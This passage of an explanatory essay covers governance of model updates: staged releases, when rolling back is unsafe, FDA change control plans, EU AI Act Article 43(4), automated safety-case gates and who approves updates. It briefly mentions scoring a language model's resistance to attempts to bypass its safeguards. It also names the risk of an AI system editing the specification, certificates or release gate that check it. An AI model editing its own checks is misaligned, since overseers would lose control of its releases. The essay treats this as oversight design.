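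The old version still controls the car during this trial, so the trial produces no data on situations that only the new version would create. For example, if the new version would follow other cars more closely, engineers can test it at those distances only by giving it some control.

The fourth step, a staged release, can catch common faults while exposing few people to them. It can't show that rare accidents won't happen, so the proof has to deal with rare faults. If ten cars make 100 trips each without a collision, engineers can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about 0.3% per trip, which would allow up to about 3,000 collisions over a million trips.

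Wang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do if the results get worse. The operator can freeze learning, return to an earlier version, narrow the operating limits or require a human review.

A staged release also leaves most cars on the old version for a while, which is fine if the revision only saves fuel. But if the revision lowers the bound on braking for a whole fleet, the operator should immediately reduce the speed limit on every car, then release the new model in stages.

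Engineers should install updates while the car is parked. A lower speed limit may come too late if it takes effect while the car is moving fast, as an earlier example showed.

### When it is unsafe to go back

Software teams often respond to a bad release by restoring the previous version, which can also restore an assumption that new data has contradicted. Suppose version 1 of the car's software assumes braking of at least 5 m/s². Tests then support only 4.2 m/s², so engineers release version 2, which assumes 4 m/s². Version 2's route planner keeps freezing, and an automatic system restores version 1. With 45 m of clear road, version 1 allows the car to travel at 21.2 m/s, although it may need 54 m to stop from that speed.

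The new tests contradict version 1's assumption, even if that version has run for months without an accident. Before restoring any version, the operator should check that its certified range includes every model consistent with the current evidence. Engineers can automate this check by marking version 1's certificate as withdrawn when the tests contradict its assumption, and configuring the update system to restore only versions with valid certificates.

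| Reason for the revision | Is the old version safe to restore? | What to restore |
|---|---|---|
| New brake pads raise the bound from 5 to 6 m/s² | Yes | The old version |
| Tests lower the bound from 5 to 4.2 m/s² | No | The old policy with a lower speed limit, if engineers have proved that combination safe |
| A retrained encoder predicts better | Yes, if its certificate still applies | The old encoder together with its filter and thresholds |

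In the last row, restoring only the encoder would leave the car with a filter calibrated for a different latent. If no earlier version is safe, the car needs its fallback controller.

### Change control plans in the United States

Makers of medical devices in the United States normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets them get permission for planned changes in advance. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022. The FDA explains how to write one for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025.

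In a plan, the maker describes each change, explains how it will develop, test and release the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release a covered change without a new application if it follows the plan exactly. A plan may cover automatic or manual updates to all devices or only to some.

The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For automatic updates, it suggests limiting what the software may change, which resembles choosing a certified range in advance. It also asks makers whether they will have criteria for reverting to an earlier version.

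Makers should compare each new version with both the original and the previous one because small losses can add up over several updates, as with the slack test. If a version fails and the maker can't fix the problem, they must record the failure and not release the change.

Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show how strict the limits are. In one, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The maker needs a new application even though the plan included the retraining. In the other, a maker retrains patient-monitoring software to detect more crises and finds that the software can now also predict them. The maker needs a new application to add that claim because the plan didn't cover it.

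An authorized plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024 (about 17%) had one.

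### A real update under a change control plan

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version uses only CT scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a change control plan, adding the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, some of whom work for IMVARIA, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients:

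| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results among 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correct results among 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was at most 10 percentage points worse on either measure. For patients with the disease, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed. The differences could be due to chance, so the test is good evidence that the update did no great harm but weak evidence that it helped. Version 1 stays in use for patients without a lung-capacity measurement, who made up 29 of the 300 in this test.

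The patients came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018, so the test can't show how either version performs with newer scanners. Both versions also detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value. A test against the old version can preserve its weaknesses, so it is a poor criterion on its own when engineers are revising a model because the old one was wrong. The plan also required version 2 to meet the original minimums of 30% and 80% on the two measures, but meeting them is little evidence of how well it works for any particular group of patients.

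### Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk AI systems, a check that they meet the Act's requirements before they go on the market. Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

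The FDA's guidance on what a plan for model changes should contain is much more specific than the EU AI Act. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to review the planned changes.

These rules don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval laws, so Article 43(4) wouldn't directly cover the car in the earlier examples.

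American and European regulators both approve documented changes, usually on evidence from tests on data, and neither system requires a formal proof. A maker could still include a proof requirement in its plan, for example by promising to release an update only if a verifier accepts the update's certificate. The regulator would then have to judge whether the model used in the proof describes the world well enough.

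### Continuously updated safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers traditionally write it as a document, which soon goes out of date if the software changes every week. Zhao proposes replacing the document with a graph of formal safety assertions that a computer updates whenever engineers change or combine components. An automatic gate then checks the graph against a safety policy and allows or blocks the release.

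In one of Zhao's examples, the gate checks a language model that looks up documents before it answers. The policy requires a score above 0.90 for finding the right documents and above 0.95 for resisting attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Zhao reports that a prototype blocked releases that violated such a policy.

The gate's reliability depends on its rules for combining claims. For two classifiers that vote, Zhao suggests a "conservative" rule that gives the pair the lower of their two robustness scores. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the pair gets 0.6. But if the classifiers never fail on the same input, both are right on only 40% of inputs. If ties count as errors, the pair's true score is then 0.4, so the gate could approve a system less robust than its recorded score indicates. Engineers should prove that such rules are correct before using them in a gate.

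### Who may approve an automatic update

Zhao's gate takes the place of human approval. This is reasonable for updates where a computer can check everything that matters, but not for those that depend on a judgement about the world. One possible division is:

| Update | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| A lower speed limit after a bad brake test | The car, immediately |
| A new braking estimate inside the certified range | An automatic check |
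| A retrained policy with a new proof for the same specification and range | The verifier, within limits that a person has approved |
| A new specification, new variables or a new use | A named person or review board |
| A new verifier or a change to the gate | Someone independent of the team that made it |

A reviewer can't read a million-line proof, but can judge whether its specification and assumptions are right. As with proof repairs, the AI system that proposes an update shouldn't be able to edit the specification, the certificate records, or the gate.

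Wang and colleagues argue that the safety case should cover the authority to approve a version or return to an earlier one. Stanford Law School asks who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment if that evidence proves inadequate. I think stopping deployment should require less authority than releasing a model. Any operator or monitor could suspend a certificate, but only a named approver could restore it.

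These rules don't help if the model belongs to another company. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, warn that the provider of a general-purpose model may retrain it and change how a medical product built on it behaves, without any action by the hospital. The product's maker should therefore use a fixed version of the model, or have a contract that requires the provider to give notice of any change in time to recheck the certificate.
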